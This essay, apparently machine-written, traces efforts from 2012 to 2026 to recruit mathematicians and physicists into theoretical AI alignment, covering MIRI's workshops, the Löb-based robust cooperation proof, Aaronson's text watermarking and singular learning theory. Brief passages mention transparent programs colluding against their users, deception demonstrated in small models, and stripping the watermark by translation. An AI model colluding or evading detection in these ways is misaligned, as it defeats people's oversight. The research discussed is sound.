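# Recruiting physicists and mathematicians into theoretical AI alignment research

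## The case for recruiting mathematicians and MIRI's attempt, 2012 to 2024

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, change something and measure the effect. Theoretical alignment research uses definitions, theorems and mathematical models. A theorist may ask what it means for a program to have a goal, or under what conditions a system that behaved well in training will keep behaving well in use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects learning theory, the mathematics of how systems generalise from data, to produce early indicators of failure, proofs that certain guarantees are impossible, and new algorithms.

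Since 2012, organisations working on theoretical AI alignment have tried to recruit mathematicians and physicists. Their case depends on the claim that skills gained in mathematics or physics research transfer to alignment theory without long retraining. This transfer claim has four parts, any of which could be false even if the others are true. First, the problem has to be mathematical, at least where the recruits will work on it. Second, the skills have to transfer, so that someone who proves theorems in geometry can do useful work on AI within months. Third, research experience has to add value; otherwise a gifted undergraduate would do as well as a mid-career researcher, meaning someone with a doctorate and several years of independent research in another field. Fourth, mid-career researchers have to be willing to move, which depends more on their careers and convictions than on mathematics.

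Recruiters are usually careful about how much of the problem they call mathematical. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey by a mathematician meant to recruit other mathematicians, claims only that preventing harm from AI is in part a mathematical problem, and leaves what AI ought to do to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. The mathematical work comes largely before training, when someone must define the behaviour they want and choose how to measure it. In Levine's example, a tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the user intended. The definition is at fault, so more training against it would not fix the problem.

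The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was an early recruiter on this argument. It began in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. Its field became agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason about themselves, make decisions and cooperate. The field usually starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learner, in which an agent is cleanly separated from its environment and exchanges actions, observations and rewards with it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an exposition of the field, examines what such a model omits, namely that a real machine is part of the world it reasons about and that, while optimising, it may start subprocesses with goals other than its own. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the purpose as knowing how to design agents that behave as intended "even in situations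 never envisioned by the programmers".

### Young talent

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, the institute said that its work required new mathematics and that it wanted to recruit young people. It considered them more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, less entrenched by careers and status games, and better at inventing new mathematics, given cognitive decline with age. Its plans included a summer programme for mathematically exceptional high-school students, costing roughly $30,000, and a presence at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

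A commenter immediately objected to the institute's focus on young people, asking whether it would turn away Edward Witten, the theoretical physicist and Fields medallist, then aged 60, if he called and offered to work on the problem. The commenter accepted that recruiters might not be able to target such people, but warned against a mindset that would exclude them. The commenter's example of someone worth waiting for was a future equivalent of John Baez, the mathematical physicist who had turned from mainstream topics to environmental problems. The institute replied that it was targeting young people but was not closed to older ones.

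That reply did not refute the claim about age, and the evidence in the thread was mixed. One participant cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls below a quarter of the peak, while the average quality of a contribution stays level. The same participant then recalled once citing studies that found the middle-aged most productive, and another pointed out that those studies used more recent data. Even Simonton's figures are a weak reason to prefer a twenty-year-old for a field that had hardly any results, since they show a decline in the quantity of work but not its average quality.

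### The workshops

In early 2013 the institute changed its name, cut back its public outreach and made mathematics its main focus. MIRI (2013) sorted the open questions about "Friendly AI", its term at the time for aligned AI, into "math problems" and "philosophy problems". The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were those nobody could yet state precisely. MIRI hoped to turn them into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for the notion of information. Math problems were also better for recruiting, because a mathematician with the right background can grasp a precisely stated problem quickly and may work on it without sharing MIRI's view of its importance. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing online, which showed that good mathematicians would look at such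 work but not that they would keep working on it.

MIRI recruited mathematicians through research workshops. At a week-long trial in November 2012, four researchers developed a probabilistic logic that partly gets around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth. MIRI held five more workshops in 2013.

| 2013 | Participants | Length | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
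| April | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | As many open problems as possible | Progress on probabilistic logic, robust cooperation and self-modifying systems |
| July | 8 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves | One main result, less progress per day than in April |
| September | 11 | 1 week | Decision theory | Extensions of robust cooperation, new test problems |
| November | 11 | 1 week | Agents that reason about themselves | Ideas that fed into December |
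| December | 13 | 1 week | As in November | Seven technical reports |

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, reported in *2013 in Review* that the workshops drew 35 different researchers that year, plus seven visitors who came only for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, one jointly in philosophy and computer science, and none in physics. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Between June and December, 227 people sent serious applications for future workshops. MIRI judged 60 of them promising and had yet to process 47. Twenty-three of the promising applicants attended a workshop that year, and about half of them had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014.

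This worked tolerably well as a way to recruit people at the start of their careers. Nate Soares, for instance, studied several textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses, reached the level needed for a workshop within the year, and was MIRI's executive director by 2016. His case supports short retraining, though one conspicuous success is weak evidence of how other recruits fared.

Muehlhauser's conclusions went against the reasoning of 2012. He wrote that the participants were very bright, but almost all were under 30 and had few publications. MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know related results, formal tools and which research tactics work, and who could write for peer review. Exposure to the problems had also led to less independent work than he had hoped. He suspected that communication was one cause, because the accomplished researchers he approached complained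 most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough or that understanding it would take more effort than they wanted to make.

The other cause is more awkward for the strategy. Muehlhauser held that many of the open problems could be presented as ordinary questions in logic or computer science, with no mention of AI, but that people who approached them that way tended to drift. They could work all day on something very close to what mattered and produce nothing of value for alignment, and the people who had contributed most were those thinking explicitly about AI. If he was right, a crisp problem gets a mathematician's attention, but the recruiter still has to explain why alignment researchers pose it, and crisp problems were supposed to avoid that long explanation.

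### A worked case: robust cooperation

One paper from the April workshop shows in detail how a tool of pure mathematics can carry over to alignment research. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1. A player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so standard theory predicts that both will defect in a single round. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) asked whether computer programs playing this game can cooperate safely if each receives the other's source code before choosing.

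Economists had known since the 1980s that a program can cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. This is safe, but even an added comment in the code ends the cooperation. If each program instead simulates the other, the simulations never end. The paper's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

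When two FairBots meet, neither seems able to cooperate first. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 resolves this. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of P in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P itself. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove, even though we would like to believe that any sentence with a proof is true. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument then runs as follows.

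1. By the first program's code, a proof of B makes it cooperate: □B → A. By the second's, □A → B. Arithmetic can verify both facts by inspecting the code.
2. Taken together: if A and B both have proofs, then both programs cooperate. In symbols, (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each half: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Chaining steps 3 and 2 gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
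5. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of P. So Peano Arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

Since a proof now exists, each search succeeds and both programs cooperate. Mutual defection would have been just as consistent at the outset, but the programs cooperate because each acts on a proof of cooperation and neither acts on a proof of defection. The argument doesn't require the two programs' texts to match, so they may be written in different languages or even use different axioms. FairBot's one weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

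The case is good evidence that skills carry over, within limits. The logic was decades old, and using it required no knowledge of machine learning. Provability logic also supplied an algorithm for working out how any two agents of this type will treat each other. But Vladimir Slepnev had already proved the central fact, that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft before the workshop, and he was a regular contributor to the decision-theory discussions that MIRI had hosted for years. The general framework around it came from the workshop. So the episode is weaker evidence that a newcomer will find the right question unaided.

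Its relevance to real AI systems is also still an open question. FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no computer can do. Critch (2016) limited the search to a fixed length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and showed that two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough. Levine lists how large it must be as an open problem. Researchers still use the idea. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), on systems of several AI agents, repeats the derivation in an appendix, and other researchers have formalised the theory in the proof checker Lean. Levine also warns that programs transparent enough to cooperate in this way could collude against the people they work for.

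### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, carried out the most thorough outside review of MIRI's output in 2016, when it was deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, so that the review would show what an additional recruit might contribute. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the question of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove or refute. The fifth dealt with systems that reason about systems like themselves.

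Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers in detail, with two advisers on each paper. The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The remaining result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, which Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey heard and assessed. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the group met for a day to compare impressions.

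The advisers judged the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. They thought the output as a whole resembled what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. This is harsh, given that the four written papers have seven authors between them. The advisers stressed the lack of supervision, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. That agrees with Muehlhauser's 2013 diagnosis and is indirect evidence that experience adds value, since senior researchers do the supervising.

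Open Philanthropy concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because funding MIRI might bring more technical people into the field. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic about the work.

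Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that two of the papers on logical uncertainty were not compelling on their own. One gave a method that respects logical relations between statements, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π comes to regard a distant digit as equally likely to be 3 or 5. The papers were interesting because the simple versions of the two methods conflicted, and trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction, the one result the outside reviewers never saw. Levine describes that result as a market in mathematical statements, where prices serve as probabilities and no trader with limited computing power and bounded risk can make unlimited profit.

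One adviser doubted that the underlying problem mattered, because real systems would reason by rules of thumb and not by proving theorems. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate something that does not work, they probably will not work either. He thought the deeper disagreement was about how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of the system's reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first. The reviews could not settle either question. He added that choosing which unresolved question to pursue was a matter of mathematical intuition, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was "really difficult" to transfer. This defends MIRI's choice of problems, but it also suggests that recruiting would be hard, because recruiting depended on explaining that choice to strangers.

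### From engineers to closure

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions, and its need shifted from mathematicians towards engineers. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". A small agent foundations team continued alongside it, but MIRI did not try to enlarge the team in 2021 or 2022. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a later project under Soares that was also short of research experience. Kwa thought that someone on the project should have done more research before. One member had a master's degree in physics, nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors for about three months. Kwa would have liked concrete computer science problems to solve, but recognised that the project existed to clear up confusions that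 came before any such problem.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the team. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The team's members, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Because MIRI praised the team's work and gave lack of time as the reason for the closure, the closure is weak evidence about whether mathematicians can do alignment theory. It is stronger evidence about how long an institution will wait for their results, which matters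 to anyone considering a move into the field.

The value of using neat problems to recruit people came up again in 2026, in the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about mathematicians leaving for AI companies. One commenter asked whether the strategy had won over anybody who would not have been persuaded by the general arguments, or had produced obviously useful work. Nobody in the thread named such a person.

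The bleakest assessment in the thread came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the kind of recruit MIRI had hoped for. According to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he took a mathematics degree at Chicago, worked on logical induction, and joined MIRI in June 2017 while on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley. He stayed seven years, according to the podcast *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), then co-founded a project on human genetic enhancement in the hope that smarter people would solve alignment. He accepted MIRI's old line that alignment is more a mathematical problem than a programming one, but thought it more conceptual than mathematical. He did not think one could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter", because few are inclined to stay with an unresolved question for years. He roughly estimated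 that even three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, similarly describes the work as neither quite mathematics, where axioms need not reflect anything real, nor quite science.

Another participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. This participant argued that programs vary so much that little can be proved about them in general, and that progress comes only in areas with enough structure. Robust cooperation is such an area. Barasz and colleagues got their results by considering only agents whose behaviour a formula of provability logic can describe, and present-day AI systems are not agents of that type.

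## Proposals to hire eminent scientists and physics postdocs, 2021 to 2025

MIRI mostly recruited people at the start of their careers. Others on the same forums wanted to offer the most accomplished living scientists enough money to switch to alignment research. Their usual example was Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

### The offer to Terence Tao

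Colbourn (2023) gave the fullest version in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, which he drafted between November 2021 and November 2022. He suggested paying $5 million for a year's work, perhaps to any Fields medallist who wanted it, and was willing to consider terms as short as three months and sums as high as $1 billion. Tao might receive $10 million and UCLA another $5 million. The money would pay for time and effort, regardless of results. A panel of leading alignment researchers would name its "dream team", and the fellowship would open with a two-week retreat, with the first week spent reading and the second with people from the field. In about as strong a form of the transfer claim as anyone has put forward, Colbourn thought the reading week might be enough preparation, because the field was so young that newcomers had little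 to catch up on.

Colbourn approached people and organisations who could have lent the scheme money or prestige, but none would run even the retreat, and the scheme was never tested. He later suspected they were wary of the risks, some of which he had listed himself. Fellows might develop a taste for wealth and leave to build more powerful AI, or they might produce clever work that missed the point but that everyone would feel obliged to take seriously. By the time he published, he thought a worldwide moratorium on developing human-level AI was more urgent.

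In 2022 a LessWrong user called P. drafted an email to Terence Tao and posted it on the site, giving readers until 23 June to object. In the draft, P. told Tao that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI both wanted him to work on alignment, called the problem very important and urgent, and pointed him to an introductory course.

The readers objected to the draft. One found it pushy, because Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's sense of what was urgent and presumably chose his work out of curiosity. This reader would have sent him the technical arguments that researchers in the field put to one another. A reader with a background in mathematics said that Tao's blog attracts cranks who tell him he is wasting his time, that he sensibly ignores them, and that an approach from another professor would be more credible. Several worried that each clumsy attempt would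 use up goodwill that a better one would need. Another said that the sender had to be a competent mathematician with an actual problem to offer. P. then heard that someone better placed would soon contact Tao, and turned to other names. A later commenter asked about the outcome, but nobody in the thread reported one.

### Yudkowsky's two objections

Yudkowsky also had doubts, the first of which was about motive. In a comment that P. quoted, he said MIRI would certainly pay Tao if Tao approached it wanting to work on the problem. But every adviser he had asked told him that people at that level will not work for money on problems that do not interest them, and MIRI had already found this broadly true of university professors.

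The mathematically trained reader in P.'s thread offered counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar, who helped to solve the problem of packing spheres as densely as possible in 24 dimensions, left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, recruited four Fields medallists. The reader could not say that money was the motive in any particular case. Colbourn acknowledged, though it weakened his own argument, that the four at Huawei all continued to work close to their earlier research. Their case fits Yudkowsky's objection quite well, because Huawei paid them to do what already interested them. Kumar did change subject, and the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman later moved to OpenAI, so the objection is not a universal rule. But none of these people took money to work on a problem that bored them, which is what the objection rules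 out.

The second objection would hold even if Tao said yes. In item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI, Yudkowsky wrote that one cannot pay "legible geniuses" from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He argued that their talent is easy to recognize because results in their fields can be judged quickly, and that they may do worse where feedback is slow. He added that they chose fields in which their talent would show. He thought they probably could not identify the real difficulties in alignment or tell good work from bad, and that their funders probably could not either.

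Colbourn answered that this might be true but that someone should find out. He also thought his panel of experts would solve part of the problem, since the funders would not have to judge talent themselves. The panel helps less with judging what people produce than with choosing them, and informed reviewers had already reached opposite views of MIRI's papers in 2016. Colbourn's position on supervision makes judging the work harder, because he wanted only progress reports and thought it silly to supervise people cleverer than their supervisors.

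Yudkowsky objected to hiring people for their reputations, but not to recruiting physicists. He preferred to promise large payments afterwards to anyone who did good work. He thought eminent people probably lack the necessary ability, but only because it is rare, which is equally true of any other recruit. He conceded that very talented people who are interested and have done their reading, especially those in their twenties, are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution. Three items later, he wrote that in a civilisation that survives, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead.

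### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

The closest thing to a trial began in the same month as Yudkowsky's list. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, was then 41 and well known for his blog, where readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson recalled answering that it was not mostly about money. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on, because he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson took a year's leave, later extended to two, and worked for OpenAI mostly from home in Texas, as a temporary contractor without equity. He kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre.

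He had known the people worried about AI since about 2006 but had kept his distance. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that a scientist needs more than an important problem. There must also be a clear mathematical theory or a supply of data, something outside the researcher that shows when an idea is wrong, and alignment had had neither. He gave string theory, the field Yudkowsky wanted to recruit from, as a cautionary example. He changed his mind when language models let researchers try out safety ideas on real systems. His account supports part of Yudkowsky's second objection, since he was used to feedback and stayed away from alignment until the field could provide it.

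OpenAI's alignment team hoped most for help from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. One of its famous theorems, IP = PSPACE, shows that a verifier with little computing power can check the answers of an immensely powerful but untrustworthy prover by asking it random questions. A person supervising a superhuman AI is in a position similar to the verifier's. But as Aaronson explained in *Theory and AI Alignment* in 2025, such theorems apply only to statements in formal mathematics. Nobody knows how to write "this AI will do what I want" in that form, and he suspected that doing so was most of the problem.

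Aaronson's best-known result was on a different topic, watermarking text. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random. Aaronson replaced the random pick with one that only looks random. A function with a secret key takes the preceding words and gives each candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. If the model's probability for that token is pᵢ, the program chooses the token for which rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is largest. To anyone without the key, each token still comes up with probability pᵢ, so the text is as good as before. But the chosen tokens tend to have values of rᵢ close to 1, so someone with the key can recompute the values over a long enough passage and identify the text as the model's with more than 99.9% confidence.

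Aaronson had a watermarking method within months of arriving at OpenAI, before it released ChatGPT, so his skills carried over quickly. OpenAI never used the method, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor that didn't watermark. Google DeepMind added a very similar method to its Gemini models. Anyone can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and translating it.

In May 2024 OpenAI broke up the team Aaronson had joined. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he said that he would look for open problems in complexity theory that bear on AI safety, and called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject a huge mistake. He now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for a group in Austin. With an undergraduate, John Dunbar, he has worked on a conjecture by his former student Paul Christiano. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center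 (ARC), which seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave.

The conjecture concerns networks that take 2n bits as input and return n numbers. In a random network, all n numbers will be negative for roughly one input in 2ⁿ, so this should happen for about 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible inputs. A network in which it never happens would be a remarkable coincidence unless its structure explains it. Christiano conjectures that there is always a short piece of evidence that lets a computer tell such a network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. If so, there is some hope of proving that a real network never does a particular bad thing. Aaronson doubts the conjecture and expects that the reason a network never does something will often be inscrutable. He and Dunbar left the question open but worked out when it makes sense to ask it, since many random networks compute almost the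 same output for every input. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the function that each neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

More than three years after he started, Aaronson wrote that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or might help. He found that good problems were scarce and invited alignment researchers to send him theirs.

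One critic of recruiting physicists later cited Aaronson's time at OpenAI as evidence that the idea had failed, arguing that he had applied techniques he already knew to problems they happened to suit and had not really helped with safety. Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether one can stamp an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable, and that work on today's misuse leads gradually to work on superhuman systems. As a test of Colbourn's scheme, his case favours the scheme, because he started with advantages that someone attracted only by the money would lack. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, knew the arguments about risk, and came because the subject had begun to interest him. His record is therefore evidence that a scientist like him can move quickly into problems near alignment. Whether this extends to the central problems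 depends on which problems one considers central, and the next proposal depended on that question.

### Wentworth's case for physicists

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher with only an undergraduate degree, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field had been recruiting the wrong people. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He assumed this comparison was accurate, referred doubters to other essays, and tried to explain how the field got that way.

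Wentworth's first explanation is selection. In his example, a newcomer named Alice works on how to make a model reveal what it knows even when its reports and the sensors around it cannot be trusted. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep funding him. It is easy to measure that Bob is making progress but very hard to measure whether that progress matters. When this happens across a field, most researchers end up working on easy problems. Wentworth granted that this model does not rule out the easy problems also being the right ones.

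Wentworth's second explanation was that people flinch from the hard part of a problem. They see no way to begin, turn to something easier within seconds, and find a justification afterwards. He blamed recruitment through student clubs of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thought the clubs brought in fairly typical science undergraduates who did not know enough to see where to start, whereas physicists who understood the hard parts tended to see it at once. He therefore wanted recruits at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", and said that a doctorate in almost any other technical field did not give comparable general skill. That would exclude many of the mathematicians whom MIRI had tried to recruit. He had tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He also wanted the physicists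 to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues would reward progress on hard problems.

A commenter doubted that the hard parts of alignment require the strengths of a physics postdoc. The commenter thought that work at this stage takes a willingness to remain confused for years without publishable results, as Einstein did before special relativity. Wentworth replied that raw intelligence was necessary but was not his main reason for naming physicists. His main reason was that they know many tools from applied mathematics, and people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools that work there. He thought that self-study could in principle supply most of this knowledge if the student stayed motivated.

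Wentworth's model for the separate community was ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. *Announcing ILIAD* invited more than 100 researchers to Berkeley for late August 2024. The topics included agent foundations, causal models of what an AI has an incentive to do, and computational mechanics, a theory from physics about the structure a system needs to predict its future. Wentworth was a speaker. According to *Announcing ILIAD2*, a second meeting of similar size followed in August 2025. The organisers planned for 150 to 200 people at the third in August 2026, according to *Announcing ILIADIII AENEID*. All three were free to attend.

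### What the critics answered

One of ILIAD's organisers was flattered but did not want the conference drawn into what the organiser called a culture war. The organiser agreed that mathematical work was neglected and perhaps crucial, but thought that much mainstream research was good, including work on debate, and that theory would produce results only by engaging with it. The organiser also thought that insulting the mainstream would make theory harder to promote. One of the conference's speakers added that people who think the mainstream is wrong should show it by doing better, because it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas. Another commenter, siding with Wentworth, argued that theory had so few people that one more researcher would add more there than in experimental work, which is a reason to recruit theorists even if other research is valuable.

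A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was sensible, since people should work where they can make progress. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of participants in MATS, the fellowship for newcomers. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reported that about 10% of MATS scholars were postdocs and that MATS wanted more. This is consistent with Wentworth's complaint that the field has few people at that level. However, the figure does not show that the other 90% were ordinary undergraduates, and it does not cover doctoral students.

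The critic who had cited Aaronson had also tried to recruit medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad and students of the École normale supérieure in France, and found that those who stayed in the field were motivated and well read, but seldom the most brilliant. These were students, however, and a colleague pointed out that the group had never tried to recruit people with research experience. The critic then listed what had done most to reduce the danger from AI, none of which needed advanced physics: a Californian bill, a public statement on the risk of extinction, companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and demonstrations of deception in small models. Wentworth could accept the whole list, because he was asking who might solve alignment, and most of these items provide time or attention for whoever does.

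Wentworth's own evidence is thin. He relied on his conversations with physicists and his impression of the people at ILIAD, most of whom did not seem likely to flinch from the hard problems. He named no physicist who had found a foothold and no result that had followed from one. A conference on alignment theory also attracts people who already have an approach to present, so by his own argument about selection it is a poor place to learn how physicists in general would react. A fair test would give the same hard problems to physicists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers who had not chosen the field, and compare their progress after a year or two. Someone would have to judge that progress, and people disagree about what counts. Aaronson found his footholds as Wentworth says physicists do, by recognising a familiar structure and borrowing tools that had worked on it, but his critic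 called the result searching under the streetlight.

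## Timaeus and singular learning theory, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus, a research organisation built around the ideas of Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet wanted to apply singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. Murfet brought to this work the tools of his own field, algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. Wentworth later hoped physicists would likewise bring the tools of their field.

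Murfet was the only mid-career academic in the group. Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology company. He entered the field through MATS under Evan Hubinger, then worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's lab. Van Wingerden had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student with a background in mathematics. They started with a $142,000 grant. *Announcing Timaeus* said that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that Timaeus would try to recruit established scientists through concrete projects close to the mathematics and physics they already knew.

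### How Murfet came to alignment

In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet described how he came to singular learning theory. He had spent decades on algebraic geometry and its links with string theory, then some years on logic. The Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how neural networks improve with scale persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content. He looked for a way to study it with the mathematics he knew and found Watanabe's book, which applies geometry to statistics. He thought this could not possibly work and put the book away, but came back to it later.

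Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask how SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email and, when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, replied that he did not think it was useful for that. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, such as Scott Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistics. But he had long considered the control of intelligent machines a serious problem, and he now believed that AI was going to work. Gietelink Oldenziel's question made him put the two beliefs together. He had also begun to find pure mathematics harder to justify, since he saw it as a slow collective effort and expected machines to do the same work soon for a few cents.

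Money played no part in this account, which fits Yudkowsky's view that eminent people have to be interested in the problem. The account gives more mixed support to the transfer claim. Murfet had already spent years teaching himself statistics and SLT out of curiosity, so his retraining was long, although no alignment funder had to pay for it.

### What the mathematics does

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of error. Textbook statistics assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function. The loss around the best setting then looks like a bowl, and more data narrows the search to the bottom. Neural networks violate this assumption. In many of them, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. SLT researchers are interested in other changes, which make no difference at one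 solution but matter at another.

In SLT, the learning coefficient λ measures how simple a solution is. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If λ is small, many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the solution is simple in the sense that specifying it takes little precision. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ around a single solution, which lets researchers compare solutions or follow one network through training.

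A Bayesian learner weights every parameter setting by how well it explains the data. The region around a solution has a free energy of about nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example at the solution, and the logarithm is natural. The learner puts most of its probability where the free energy is lowest.

A model with a single parameter w shows the effect. If the loss is w², it is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. At n = 1,000, log n is about 6.91, and the penalties λ log n are about 3.45 and 1.73. If both solutions fit equally well, the learner gives the flatter one about 5.6 times as much weight, ignoring constants that do not grow with n.

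Now suppose that the flatter solution has a slightly higher loss, by 0.001 per example. At 1,000 examples the extra loss totals 1, which is less than the 1.73 advantage from being flatter, so the learner still selects the flatter solution. After about 1,900 examples the extra loss exceeds the advantage, and the learner switches to the more accurate, more complex solution. SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

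With more parameters, one can sometimes find λ by counting the squares in the loss and halving the result. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, λ is 10/2 = 5. If two of the ten parameters make no difference, only eight squares remain and λ is 4. Counting fails where the solutions form a shape with crossings or sharp points. For example, the solutions for the loss (w₁w₂)² form two crossing lines, and at the crossing one can move along either line but not both at once. For the loss (x² − y³)², they form a curve with a sharp point at the origin, where λ is 5/12.

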